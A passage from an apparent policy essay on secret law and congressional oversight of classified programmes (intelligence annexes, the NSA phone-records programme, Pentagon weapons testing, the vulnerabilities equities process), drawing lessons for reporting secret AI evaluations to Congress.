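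Bush's signing statement loosened the arrangement further. The ban was in the act itself, so it bound the Pentagon whatever the status of the annex. But the boundary between the banned project and the permitted one depended partly on the secret description. If that description was only advice, the executive branch could decide for itself how closely the new programme could resemble the old one.

In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that parts of the original research had carried on under new names at a research office based at the NSA's headquarters. Only someone with the annex could have checked whether this was the programme that Congress had authorised or a way round the ban, because the report and the public text of the act did not contain enough information to tell.

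### The drone amendment

In a 2013 speech, President Obama suggested that the CIA's drone strike programme could move to the Department of Defense. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the CIA to keep it. She inserted a classified amendment in a spending bill to discourage the move, according to *A Growing Body of Secret Intelligence Law* (Aftergood, 2015).

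The bill was a $1.1 trillion package to fund the whole government for the rest of fiscal 2014, and the amendment was in the annex to its defence portion. Appropriators introduced the package in the week of 13 January 2014. The House had passed it by Wednesday the 15th, with 359 votes to 67 according to the Congressional Record (2014). That night the *Washington Post* published a story by Greg Miller about a secret provision restricting the use of money to transfer the drone campaign, citing unnamed US officials. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

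John McCain, a senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, learned of the provision from the *Post*. Roll Call's *McCain* (2014) reported that he had not been told about it, although it affected the department his committee oversees. On the day of the Senate vote he read the *Post*'s story aloud on the floor, which put it in the Congressional Record. He objected to the secrecy and to appropriators making policy, which is the authorising committees' job. He told the appropriators' leaders that this was "not their business", according to The Hill's *McCain scolds appropriators for drone move*.

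The episode is good evidence that an annex can constrain a President. Obama had publicly suggested a change, and a few legislators used their control of money to obstruct it without having to argue their case in public. The episode is much weaker evidence of control by Congress as a whole. Lawfare's *Congressional Control of Intelligence Programs (sometimes)* describes quarrels within the Senate and between Congress and the executive. Hundreds of House members had voted for the package before the story appeared. They were entitled to read the annex, but they had at most a few days to do so and no particular reason to look for a decision about drones in a bill that funded the whole government.

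The Federation of American Scientists' *Sen. McCain Blasts Secret Legislation on Drone Policy* (2014) describes the drone provision as an important national policy that Congress "literally" wrote into law in secret. That may be an overstatement, because by 2014 the recurring clauses in the defence acts covered only budget tables. A written restriction on moving a programme would have been law only if it formed part of such a table or if another sentence in the public act gave it force. Otherwise it was committee direction, which the Pentagon would probably have followed anyway. The press accounts do not show whether the restriction was law or committee direction.

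The public learned of the provision from officials who were willing to talk, and the *Post* could report only what they chose to describe. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the provision banned the transfer or set conditions for it, or whether it lapsed when the fiscal year ended. Legislators can also find it hard to object publicly to a secret provision. McCain could speak freely because his information came from a newspaper. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and a critic of government surveillance, complained in the Washington Examiner's *Secret congressional laws are getting out of control, critics say* of a double standard, in which people who defend secret programmes disclose classified details without punishment while critics risk prison.

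### Section 130f and the deleted sentence

A month before the drone dispute, Congress had put a different kind of reference to an annex into permanent law. Section 1041 of the fiscal 2014 defence authorisation act created section 130f of title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. The new section required the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees promptly in writing after any "sensitive military operation", meaning a mission to kill or capture someone away from a recognised battlefield.

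The military also supports operations that the intelligence agencies run under a different law, the National Security Act. Congress did not say publicly what the Secretary had to report about this support. Section 130f stated only that the classified annex to the 2014 act "addressed" it. Such a reference to one year's annex was unusual in the permanent code, because anyone who read the section years later would have needed a secret document from 2014 to know the full rule.

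Rudesill left this sentence out of the 124 because the word "addressed" does not clearly oblige anyone to comply with the annex, though the annex would help a court or a government lawyer interpret the section. The exclusion suggests that the count was cautious.

Congress deleted the sentence when it revised section 130f in the fiscal 2017 authorisation act. Rudesill praised this as a rare case of Congress trimming secret law, and recommended that all such law expire automatically after a few years. The deletion removed a public reference to the secret rule, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether anything changed for the Pentagon. Congress may have dropped the rule, moved it to a later annex or decided that other reporting laws covered the same ground.

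Of the three cases, section 130f is the most useful for AI evaluations because it covers agency reporting to Congress. Public law set out the basic duty and named the official, the trigger and the committees to be notified. Anyone could read these terms and criticise them, for example because "promptly" set no deadline. Only the part about helping intelligence agencies was secret. A similar law for AI testing could state publicly which results an agency must report and to whom, and leave to an annex only the details that would expose a secret network or operation.

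But the notices are secret, so the public cannot tell whether the Secretary sends one after every operation. The committees would have trouble checking too, since they would first need to hear of an operation from someone else. Goitein adds that legislators have less reason to oversee an agency rigorously when their constituents are not watching.

### Whether any annex has become public

A decade after Rudesill's study, it appears still to be true that no complete annex has become public.

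Parts of the annexes have become public, mostly by accident or because disclosure suited someone. President George H. W. Bush revealed the existence of section 105 and its proviso by objecting to it, and a CIA memorandum preserved a House committee's worries about psychic research. The Senate Intelligence Committee has also described some of its own secret instructions. According to Aftergood, it disclosed in 2015 that the previous year's annex had directed a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to strengthen oversight of intelligence and reduce duplication. That instruction could probably have appeared in a public report without harm, which suggests that committees put some material in annexes for convenience. However, little can be inferred about the withheld pages from a few harmless sentences that a committee chose to release.

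Old annexes stay secret partly because nobody has to review them. Executive agencies' classified records normally come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, but Congress has no equivalent rule for its own. In 2007 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on releasing secret records, called the procedures for classified committee reports "irregular and limited" and recommended formal ones. Eight years later, Aftergood found that, with few exceptions, nobody had acted on the advice. Bradley Moss, a national security lawyer quoted by the Washington Examiner, proposed applying the executive's automatic review to Congress's secret provisions. Under a 25-year rule, the annex that Congress declared in 1990 to have "the force and effect of law" would have come up for release in 2015.

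## What legislators knew about the phone-records programme

McCain objected that nobody had told him about the drone provision. But the executive branch described the NSA's phone-records programme in writing and asked that every member of Congress be able to read the description before voting. The dispute over that programme is therefore a good test of whether legislators scrutinise a secret once they have access to it.

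The phone-records programme was based on a public law with no classified annex, but the government kept its use of that law secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism statute of October 2001, let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation if a judge approved. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which meets in private and usually hears only the government's lawyers, began ordering phone companies to give the NSA their calling records in bulk. The records show which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

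### What the committees heard

The best account of who knew what is Christopher Donesa's *Is “Secret Law” Really Either?* (2014). Donesa was chief counsel to the House Intelligence Committee from 2004 to 2013 and worked on the law, so he had a stake in the answer. In the programme's first years, the NSA collected the records on President Bush's authority alone, without using section 215. The executive seems to have briefed only the intelligence committees, a few senior appropriators and some congressional leaders then.

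In January 2007, eight months after the FISA court took over authorising the phone-records programme, the Justice Department offered briefings to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, which handle bills on surveillance law. From then on, it regularly sent material to both Judiciary Committees and both Intelligence Committees.

The committees heard more in 2009, after the NSA admitted to the court that it had been breaking the rules for searching the records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later obtained some of the documents through a lawsuit. They include ACLU's *June 29, 2009 NSA Notification Memorandum to HPSCI* (2013), an NSA memo on its review of the programme, and ACLU's *NSA Joint Statement Before the House* (2013), which officials prepared for a closed House hearing in October 2009. Members of these committees who paid attention knew the essentials well before Congress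 voted on renewing section 215.

### The papers for all members

Most members sat on none of these committees. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009, and on 30 September the House Intelligence Committee asked for a document it could show to the other members. The Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page paper on 14 December, agreeing that all members should have access to information about the programme.

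The paper clearly disclosed the main point, that the government was not collecting only suspects' records. It described orders covering "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States.

Other parts were less informative. The department blamed the rule-breaking on "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors" and stressed that nobody had found bad faith. It left out the FISA court's conclusion, from that March, that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the rules. It also did not mention that a single search could open the calling records of every number two links away from a suspect's, usually thousands of numbers. It did not explain how everyone's records could be "relevant" to an investigation, as the statute had required since 2006. The FISA court had not yet written an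 opinion explaining this either, so members had no legal reasoning to examine.

The two intelligence committees then kept the paper for about two months. They told their colleagues about it in letters of 23 and 24 February 2010, according to emptywheel (2013), a national security blog that traced the notices. President Obama signed a one-year extension of section 215 on 27 February, so members had at most a few days to read and understand the paper, consult the few people allowed to discuss it, and propose a change.

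On 2 February 2011 the Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated paper and again asked that all members have access. The Senate Intelligence Committee offered it to every senator. The House committee, under its new chairman, the Republican Mike Rogers, did not offer it to other members, although it had almost four months before Congress passed the four-year renewal in late May.

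House members who had served in the previous Congress had at least been offered the first paper, but those first elected in November 2010 had been offered neither. "Nobody I've spoken to in my legislative class remembers seeing any such document," Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican in that group, told the *Guardian* (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2013). Amash suspected that the committee had held the paper back to make sure the renewal passed, but no public evidence shows its motive. The committee pointed to briefings it had held for members, but emptywheel's *Mike Rogers’ Excuses for Withholding Dragnet Notice Get Stupider* noted that these took place in 2013, two years after the vote.

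By emptywheel's count in *65 2010 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice of Section 215*, 65 first-term members voted for the renewal without having been told of the programme. The House passed it by 250 votes to 153, so it would have failed if all 65 had voted against it, though there is little reason to think they all would have. In the Senate, where every member could read the paper on the programme, the renewal passed by 72 votes to 23, a proportionally wider margin. The chambers differed in too many other ways for this to show how the paper affected anyone's vote, but access to it plainly did not lead most senators to oppose the renewal.

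Nobody has published a count of the members who read either paper. Feinstein, the Senate committee's chair, insisted in 2013 that Congress had known about the programme. Rush Holt, a House Democrat first elected in 1998, said of the 2011 paper, "I was not aware of the document," according to IVN's *Justin Amash Claims Documents Were Withheld on NSA Programs*. Few members read the annexes, so few probably read the papers even where the committees offered them.

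### The rules of the reading room

Members need no clearance, but they must follow secrecy rules. Before seeing classified information, House members and staff must swear an oath not to disclose it, and the Ethics Committee can act against anyone who breaks that oath. Senate Resolution 400 forbids disclosure except through set procedures, and the Intelligence Committee can refer a breach to the Senate's ethics committee.

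The House also restricts what its own members may see. Its rules normally let any member read any committee's records, but Donesa points out that they exempt the Intelligence Committee's. They also give that committee "exclusive" oversight of intelligence sources and methods. When the programme was secret, the rules used that word for no other committee's jurisdiction. Other members can apply to the committee to see a document. If the executive has supplied a document for all members to read, the chairman may also share it with them. Rogers could therefore have offered the 2011 paper to the whole House, but no rule required him to. A law that sent AI test results to a committee would leave its chair with similar discretion unless the law named the other readers.

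The Justice Department's conditions for reading the papers were much like those for the annexes. Members could read them only during a limited period, in the intelligence committee's secure offices, with a committee employee present. Executive officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions. Cleared staff of the intelligence and judiciary committees and of the party leaders could read the papers too, but a member's personal aides could not. When the programme later came before the courts, the government did not dispute that members had been unable to discuss it with their staff.

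The law professor Heidi Kitrosser warned a Senate subcommittee about this problem before either paper existed. In *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser*, Kitrosser (2008) argued that members often lack the time or expertise to understand a complex intelligence programme without their staff. Excluding staff does little for security, because staff, unlike members, have clearances. Kitrosser proposed a legal presumption that staff may attend, which the executive could overcome only by objecting in writing and negotiating terms with the members involved. The public might eventually see the objection, which would discourage frivolous ones.

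Kitrosser also doubted that members have much reason to press for information. A member who demands secret details and is later blamed for a leak suffers politically, while one who accepts the administration's refusal usually does not. Better reading rooms would not change these incentives. The committees also did most of their work out of voters' sight. Goitein counted 165 closed and 15 open hearings in the Senate Intelligence Committee between 2011 and 2014, and 71 closed and 18 open in its House counterpart.

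The intelligence committees do have a way to make a secret public, which the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) sets out. In the Senate it works like this:

1. The Intelligence Committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. It consults the majority and minority leaders and then notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object in writing and explain why national security outweighs the public interest.
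4. If the President objects, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session. It can approve the disclosure in whole or part, reject it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The House procedure is similar. After an objection, the committee may vote to refer the matter to the full House with a recommendation. If the House does not approve it, the matter returns to the committee for further review.

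This formally lets Congress overrule the President, but a majority of the committee must first want disclosure, so the procedure is little use to a minority that objects to a secret programme. The House committee used it in January 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump supported its publication, so the vote did not test what happens when a President resists.

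### Objecting without saying why

Wyden and Mark Udall, another Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, were in that minority. They believed the government was misreading section 215 but could not say publicly how. When the renewal reached the Senate floor in May 2011, Wyden proposed an amendment declaring that officials "should not secretly reinterpret public laws" in ways that conflicted with the public's understanding of them. He warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned what the government was doing. The two senators withdrew the amendment after Feinstein promised hearings.

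Their warning was of some use to other senators, who could read the committee's paper to learn what it meant. House members who heard it that month had no such paper, and the public had only the senators' word that something was wrong.

The secrecy rules constrained Wyden even more in March 2013. At an open hearing, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so without revealing the programme, and the public remained misinformed for another three months.

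Wyden and Udall could have taken the more drastic step of disclosing the programme in Congress, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the Senate can still punish its members, and even expel them. A senator who disclosed the programme would probably also have lost the committee seat that gave them access to information about later secret programmes.

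### Whether Congress had consented

The government later argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing section 215. It relied on a doctrine called ratification. When Congress re-enacts a law without changing it, courts presume that Congress knew how courts or agencies had interpreted the law and accepted that interpretation.

Donesa defends the votes of 2010 and 2011 on similar grounds. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and the House chose to entrust the details of intelligence work to one committee. Members who follow that committee's advice are still making law. They also routinely pass laws without foreseeing how officials will use them. Donesa cites the 2001 resolution authorising force against those behind the September 11 attacks. Later administrations used it to justify detentions and drone strikes that its text does not mention.

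Members also had hints. A Justice Department official told a House subcommittee in public that some section 215 orders supported "important and highly sensitive intelligence collection operations", and members could have asked what those operations were.

Two courts had accepted the ratification argument by the end of 2013. In a passage Donesa quotes, Judge Claire Eagan of the FISA court considered it enough that "each Member was presented with an opportunity to learn" about the programme. She saw no need to ask how many of the 535 members had done so. But not every House member had that opportunity in 2011, as Amash had said publicly more than two weeks before Eagan's opinion.

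The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, rejected the ratification argument in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). It ruled against the programme mainly because of the text of section 215. Judge Gerard Lynch wrote for the court that records are not "relevant to an authorized investigation" merely because they might prove useful in some future one. Ratification was the government's fallback argument, and Lynch rejected it because re-enacting a law cannot change its plain meaning. He also found that the presumption that Congress knows how others have interpreted a law is weak when the government has deliberately limited that knowledge, and he cited the restrictions on reading the 2009 paper and the House committee's failure to share the 2011 one.

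The third reason was that ratification depends on publicity. Lynch accepted that courts do not normally count how many legislators knew of an interpretation. But people who dislike a published interpretation can normally complain to their representatives, so if Congress leaves the law unchanged, that is some evidence that it accepts the interpretation. Hardly anyone outside the government knew about this one, so the absence of complaints was not evidence of acceptance. On this reasoning, even a paper that all 535 members had read might not have been enough.

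The Second Circuit's argument about the 2011 vote is stronger than Donesa's. Donesa shows that the House followed its own rules, but if those rules let one committee keep everyone else uninformed, a vote of the full House adds little to the committee's own approval. His case is stronger for 2010, when both committees offered the paper, though very late. He also concedes that secrecy hurt the programme politically, since the government's handling of it made the next renewal harder.

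Congress behaved differently once the programme was public. In July 2013, less than two months after the first leak, Amash proposed an amendment to end bulk collection. It lost by 205 votes to 217, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*. It would have passed if seven of the members who opposed it had voted for it instead.

The Second Circuit ruled on 7 May 2015, with section 215 due to expire on 1 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper* records that the court declined to halt the programme because it wanted Congress to debate it first. This time Congress could debate the legal question in the open. According to a filing by the plaintiffs, reproduced by emptywheel (2015), legislators cited the ruling hundreds of times and Senator Rand Paul read long passages into the record. In June Congress passed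 the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* pointed out that if Congress had renewed the section unchanged, courts might well have treated that as consent, because everyone now knew what the section was being used for.

The paper of December 2009 had included the central fact in these debates, that the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's calling records. But publicity also revealed details that the paper had omitted, including how badly the NSA had broken the court's rules, so some members may have changed their minds because they learned more. Others probably changed theirs because their voters were now watching. The votes alone don't show how much each reason mattered, though both depended on information that the reading rooms had not provided.

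### Britain's published reports with deletions

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does more to inform the public about secret work. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, read secret material from the intelligence agencies and publish reports with asterisks where they have removed text, so readers can see where something is missing and often roughly what it concerns. In March 2015 a committee report revealed that the agencies held "bulk personal datasets", large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest. But this came almost two years after Snowden's leaks had forced surveillance into public debate.

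The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives the government considerable control over the committee. The Prime Minister nominates its members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and Parliament can only accept or reject the names. Ministers can withhold some sensitive information. The committee generally cannot examine a current operation unless the Prime Minister asks it to or the agencies volunteer the information.

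Every report goes to the Prime Minister before Parliament sees it. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can require it to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work, but the published version must say whether anything was removed. The act sets no deadline for this review. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December, and it was not published until July 2020. The committee did not publish the report's classified annex.

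The committee has complained repeatedly about its independence and resources. Its staff work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, although the committee is supposed to oversee some of that department's intelligence work. In its 2022–23 annual report, the committee asked for its staff to be moved elsewhere and noted that no Prime Minister had met it since December 2014. In 2025 its chairman, Lord Beamish, warned that without more money it might be unable to keep working.

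## Secret weapons tests and software flaws reported to Congress

Two American laws require officials to send Congress secret technical findings even if no one asks for them, which gives legislators a firmer claim to secrets than Britain's committee has. One law covers combat tests of new weapons, and the other covers software flaws that the government has found and may be keeping for its own hackers.

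### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. In an operational test, the kind of troops who will use a weapon try it in the field under realistic combat conditions. The armed services run these tests through their own test organisations. The Director approves the test plans, judges the results and can send observers.

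Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the Director independent of every official who buys weapons. The President must choose a civilian, without regard to party and with the Senate's consent, and must tell both chambers of Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The Director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval and has access to any department record the Director considers necessary. The Director must also answer questions about operational testing from any committee of Congress.

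Section 4171, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, makes full production of a major weapon wait for the Director's report:

1. The Director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, and decides how many units the Pentagon must buy for the test.
2. The service carries out the test. The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
3. The Director writes a report on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat.
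4. The report goes to the Secretary and to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.
5. Once the committees have received it, the Pentagon may make its final decision to go beyond "low-rate initial production", the limited early batches.

At the fourth step, the committees must get the report "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary did, a safeguard that the briefings on the phone-records programme lacked. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot rewrite the report or send a selective summary like the Justice Department's 2009 paper.

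The fifth step only requires that the committees receive the report. The Pentagon may still order full production the next day, even if the Director finds that the weapon doesn't work. Any penalty has to come from legislators, who can cut the programme's funding or write conditions into the next defence act. The Pentagon can also send a weapon into operational use before the production decision, in which case the Director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

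### The F-35 and the production decision of 2024

The F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme, shows how the rule works. Formal operational testing began in December 2018, and the Pentagon expected to decide on full production about a year later. But part of the test needed a simulator to give pilots denser air defences than any test range could offer, and the simulator took years longer than planned. The last simulated missions ended in September 2023. The Director's classified report followed in February 2024, and on 12 March the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, approved full production.

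The department followed the sequence that section 4171 requires, and the committees had the secret findings before the decision. But by then Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had built nearly 1,000 of the jets and was building more than 100 in most years, all classed as low-rate production. A bad report would have come when the government already owned a large fleet. The delay did put pressure on the Pentagon to finish the tests, because the programme could not formally leave low-rate production without them.

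Outsiders could not read the classified report, but they knew about some of the aircraft's problems because the Director's public annual reports had criticised its reliability for years.

Under Section 4171, an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation doesn't count as an operational test for the production decision, so the Pentagon could not have relied on the simulator alone. The F-35 had also flown real trials. By this standard, most AI hacking evaluations are closer to laboratory work, but the Mythos test was more like a field trial because it used live classified systems.

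### The public edition

In addition to the report on each weapon, the Director must send a yearly summary of all operational testing to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. The services may comment on a draft, but the Director can issue the summary without their comments if those are late. In 2016 Congress set an end date for this duty, but it extended the date twice and removed it in December 2021.

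Since 1994, any Director who sends Congress a classified annual report has also had to send an unclassified version. Critics of the Pentagon have defended the unclassified version for years. In 2018 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the Director after hearing that the next report might appear only in classified form. The Director's office denied this.

A few years later, under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, the office began releasing less to the public without classifying more. It prepared a less detailed edition of its report for the public and a fuller one for officials and legislators. The fuller edition was marked as controlled unclassified information, a label for unclassified material that the government still restricts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, protested that this would hinder efforts to fix unsafe or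 ineffective weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*.

Congress responded in December 2022 by amending section 139. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the Director must now also submit a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) says that year's legislation restated the importance of keeping the reports public.

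On 30 July 2026 the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Its Director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said the links were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

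The worry is reasonable in principle, since harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one when combined, and AI makes combining them easier. But it is a poor reason to withdraw old reports, which any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded long ago. The removal was also incomplete. POGO (2026) found that anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the department's website on 17 August, and then posted its own copies. Critics quoted by Defense News saw the move as another step in reducing scrutiny of a department that was asking for a record $1.5 trillion.

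Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress an unrestricted version but doesn't require anyone to put that version online. POGO's better argument that the removal was illegal rests on section 122a of the same title, which requires the Pentagon to make its required reports to Congress available to the public. A law on AI evaluations would need to state the duty to publish separately from the duty to report.

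Henninger's part in the removal also shows a limit to the Director's independence. Section 139 protects the Director against pressure from the officials who buy weapons, but it does much less to keep reports available to readers when the Director wants them taken down.

### The staff cuts of 2025

Staff cuts were a larger threat to the reports. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to dismiss much of its civilian staff. In his memorandum, he predicted that this would save more than $300 million a year. The office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

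Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, also a Democrat, set out the effects in a letter of August 2026 that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published. They drew on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which put the fall in authorised civilian posts at 126 to 30. Some posts have since returned. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives 45 by January 2026. (The same table's entries for May 2025 add up to only 89, so it seems to leave out some of the 126.)

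The number of weapons programmes under the Director's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. The remaining staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Hegseth had also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that held the office's test data, and the staff could not access it for about two months. They also had less access to the secure rooms needed for work on classified programmes.

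GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". A weapon could have a defect that neither the Pentagon's leaders nor Congress would learn about from a test report. GAO did not find that the weapons themselves had become worse.

The Pentagon justified the cuts by citing a "comprehensive internal review" but refused to give Senator Elizabeth Warren any study behind them, according to a later letter from her office. The department had told her on 5 August 2025 that 251 programmes were on the oversight list. Two days later, the testing office removed 94 of them from the list on its website. Outsiders could notice the change because the list was public at the time.

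*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports a different explanation from unnamed sources, who linked the decision at least partly to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. Nobody has produced a document that proves this, but the claim is hard to rule out because the department has said nothing about its own analysis.

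LaPlante, who had approved the F-35 and had since left the government, was among those who objected. His objection carries some weight because the office, known as DOT&E, had been able to delay his own decisions. "You need to have DOT&E to tell you that you tested right," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He argued that a programme's managers and builders may not tell you that.

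Section 139 already required the Director to have "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth made the cuts. Congress then added section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. Warren and Norcross read GAO's audit as proof that the Pentagon is not complying. Neither provision specifies a number of posts or an amount of money, so a Secretary can argue that a smaller office is sufficient.

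Another gap in the rule on full production is that it applies to major programmes, while the Pentagon increasingly develops weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress gave the Pentagon's testing office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of this work. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office's oversight list still included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts by February 2026. Staff at the office told GAO they worried that the services could choose the faster route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicit requirements for these programmes and for classified ones.

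### What AI evaluators could borrow

Like the Director, CAISI tests systems that other organisations built. But the Director can demand any record in the Pentagon, while CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. AI evaluators also have no comparable duty to report to Congress.

The power to delay production would be hard to transfer to AI. The Pentagon is the customer for a fighter jet, so section 4171 restricts only how the government spends its own money. AI developers sell mainly to companies and the public, so a law that delayed a model's release until Congress received a report would restrict a private business, and legislators would have to justify it as regulation. They could more easily apply the rule to government purchases, barring agencies from putting a model on classified networks until the committees had its test results.

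The Director's report on the F-35 came more than five years after the aircraft's operational tests began, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. Even a report that took half a year would often describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

The duty to send Congress an unedited report would be easy to apply to secret AI evaluations. It takes little work, it works for secret material, and it would have let members check the conflicting accounts of the Mythos test against the testers' own report.

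### Software flaws the government may keep

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. When an American agency finds one, it can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. If it keeps quiet, it risks a criminal or foreign spy finding the same flaw.

The government decides whether to disclose software flaws it knows about through the vulnerabilities equities process ("equities" are the agencies' competing interests). It set up the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Intelligence officials denied this and revealed the process to support their claim that they normally disclose such flaws.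 But agencies had largely failed to follow the process in its first three years. Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalled that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only internally. This history comes from *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day.

The agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how each choice would affect their work. The review board includes agencies that mainly attack foreign networks and others that mainly defend American ones. If its members cannot agree, they vote. If they vote to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw every year,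 or within a day if it learns that someone else is exploiting it.

In 2017, a revised charter put the National Security Council in charge and favoured disclosure unless the government had a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But some flaws never reach the board because an agency bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government under a similar understanding. A seller may want such an agreement in order to sell the same flaw to other customers. Agencies must report these exclusions to the board's chair, but the board does not decide what happens to the flaws.

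### The yearly report to the intelligence committees

Congress has written only the reporting into law. The President can change the rest of the process at will, although any intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides whether to submit a flaw must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. Under section 3316a of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, which Congress enacted in 2019, the Director of National Intelligence sends those committees a classified report each year. It must give:

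- the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review
- how many of those the government disclosed to the software's maker or the public
- the number excluded from review, by category

An unclassified appendix must give the number of software flaws disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix in 2022.

The committees can subtract the second figure from the first to estimate how many of the year's flaws the government kept, but the public cannot because the first figure is secret. The law entitles even the committees only to totals and gives them no right to learn which products contain the secret flaws, how dangerous those flaws are or why the board kept them.

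The only appendix that Zero Day could find covers fiscal 2023, and Senator Wyden published it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosed flaws. Of these, 29 were new that year and 10 were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the board. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it, although they had known for more than three years that the law required this figure. A law on AI evaluations would therefore have to require testers to record the data as well as report it.

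The figure of 39 is hard to judge without knowing how many flaws the government kept secret. Officials had long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws that went through review. If that was true of the new flaws in fiscal 2023, the government kept no more than three of them, but if it disclosed only half, it kept 29. The published figure also leaves out flaws that bypassed the board, and it doesn't show how long the government had been using the ten older flaws. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND found that the flaws in one collection had generally lasted seven years or more before the makers learned of them or removed them by accident.

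Wyden's office told Zero Day that the classified versions are not enough for the committees to oversee the process properly. An aide complained that the public doesn't know how often the agencies that attack networks outvote the ones that defend them. An annual count of split votes would reveal this without identifying any flaw, so secrecy about particular software is not a good reason to withhold the count.

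The law does not require any action in response to a troubling report. Even if the number of secret flaws doubled, the board would not have to reopen any decision, and the agencies would not have to stop using any flaw. The weapons law at least makes the Pentagon wait for its report, whereas here the committees learn the totals only after the government has made its decisions.

### AI as a finder of flaws

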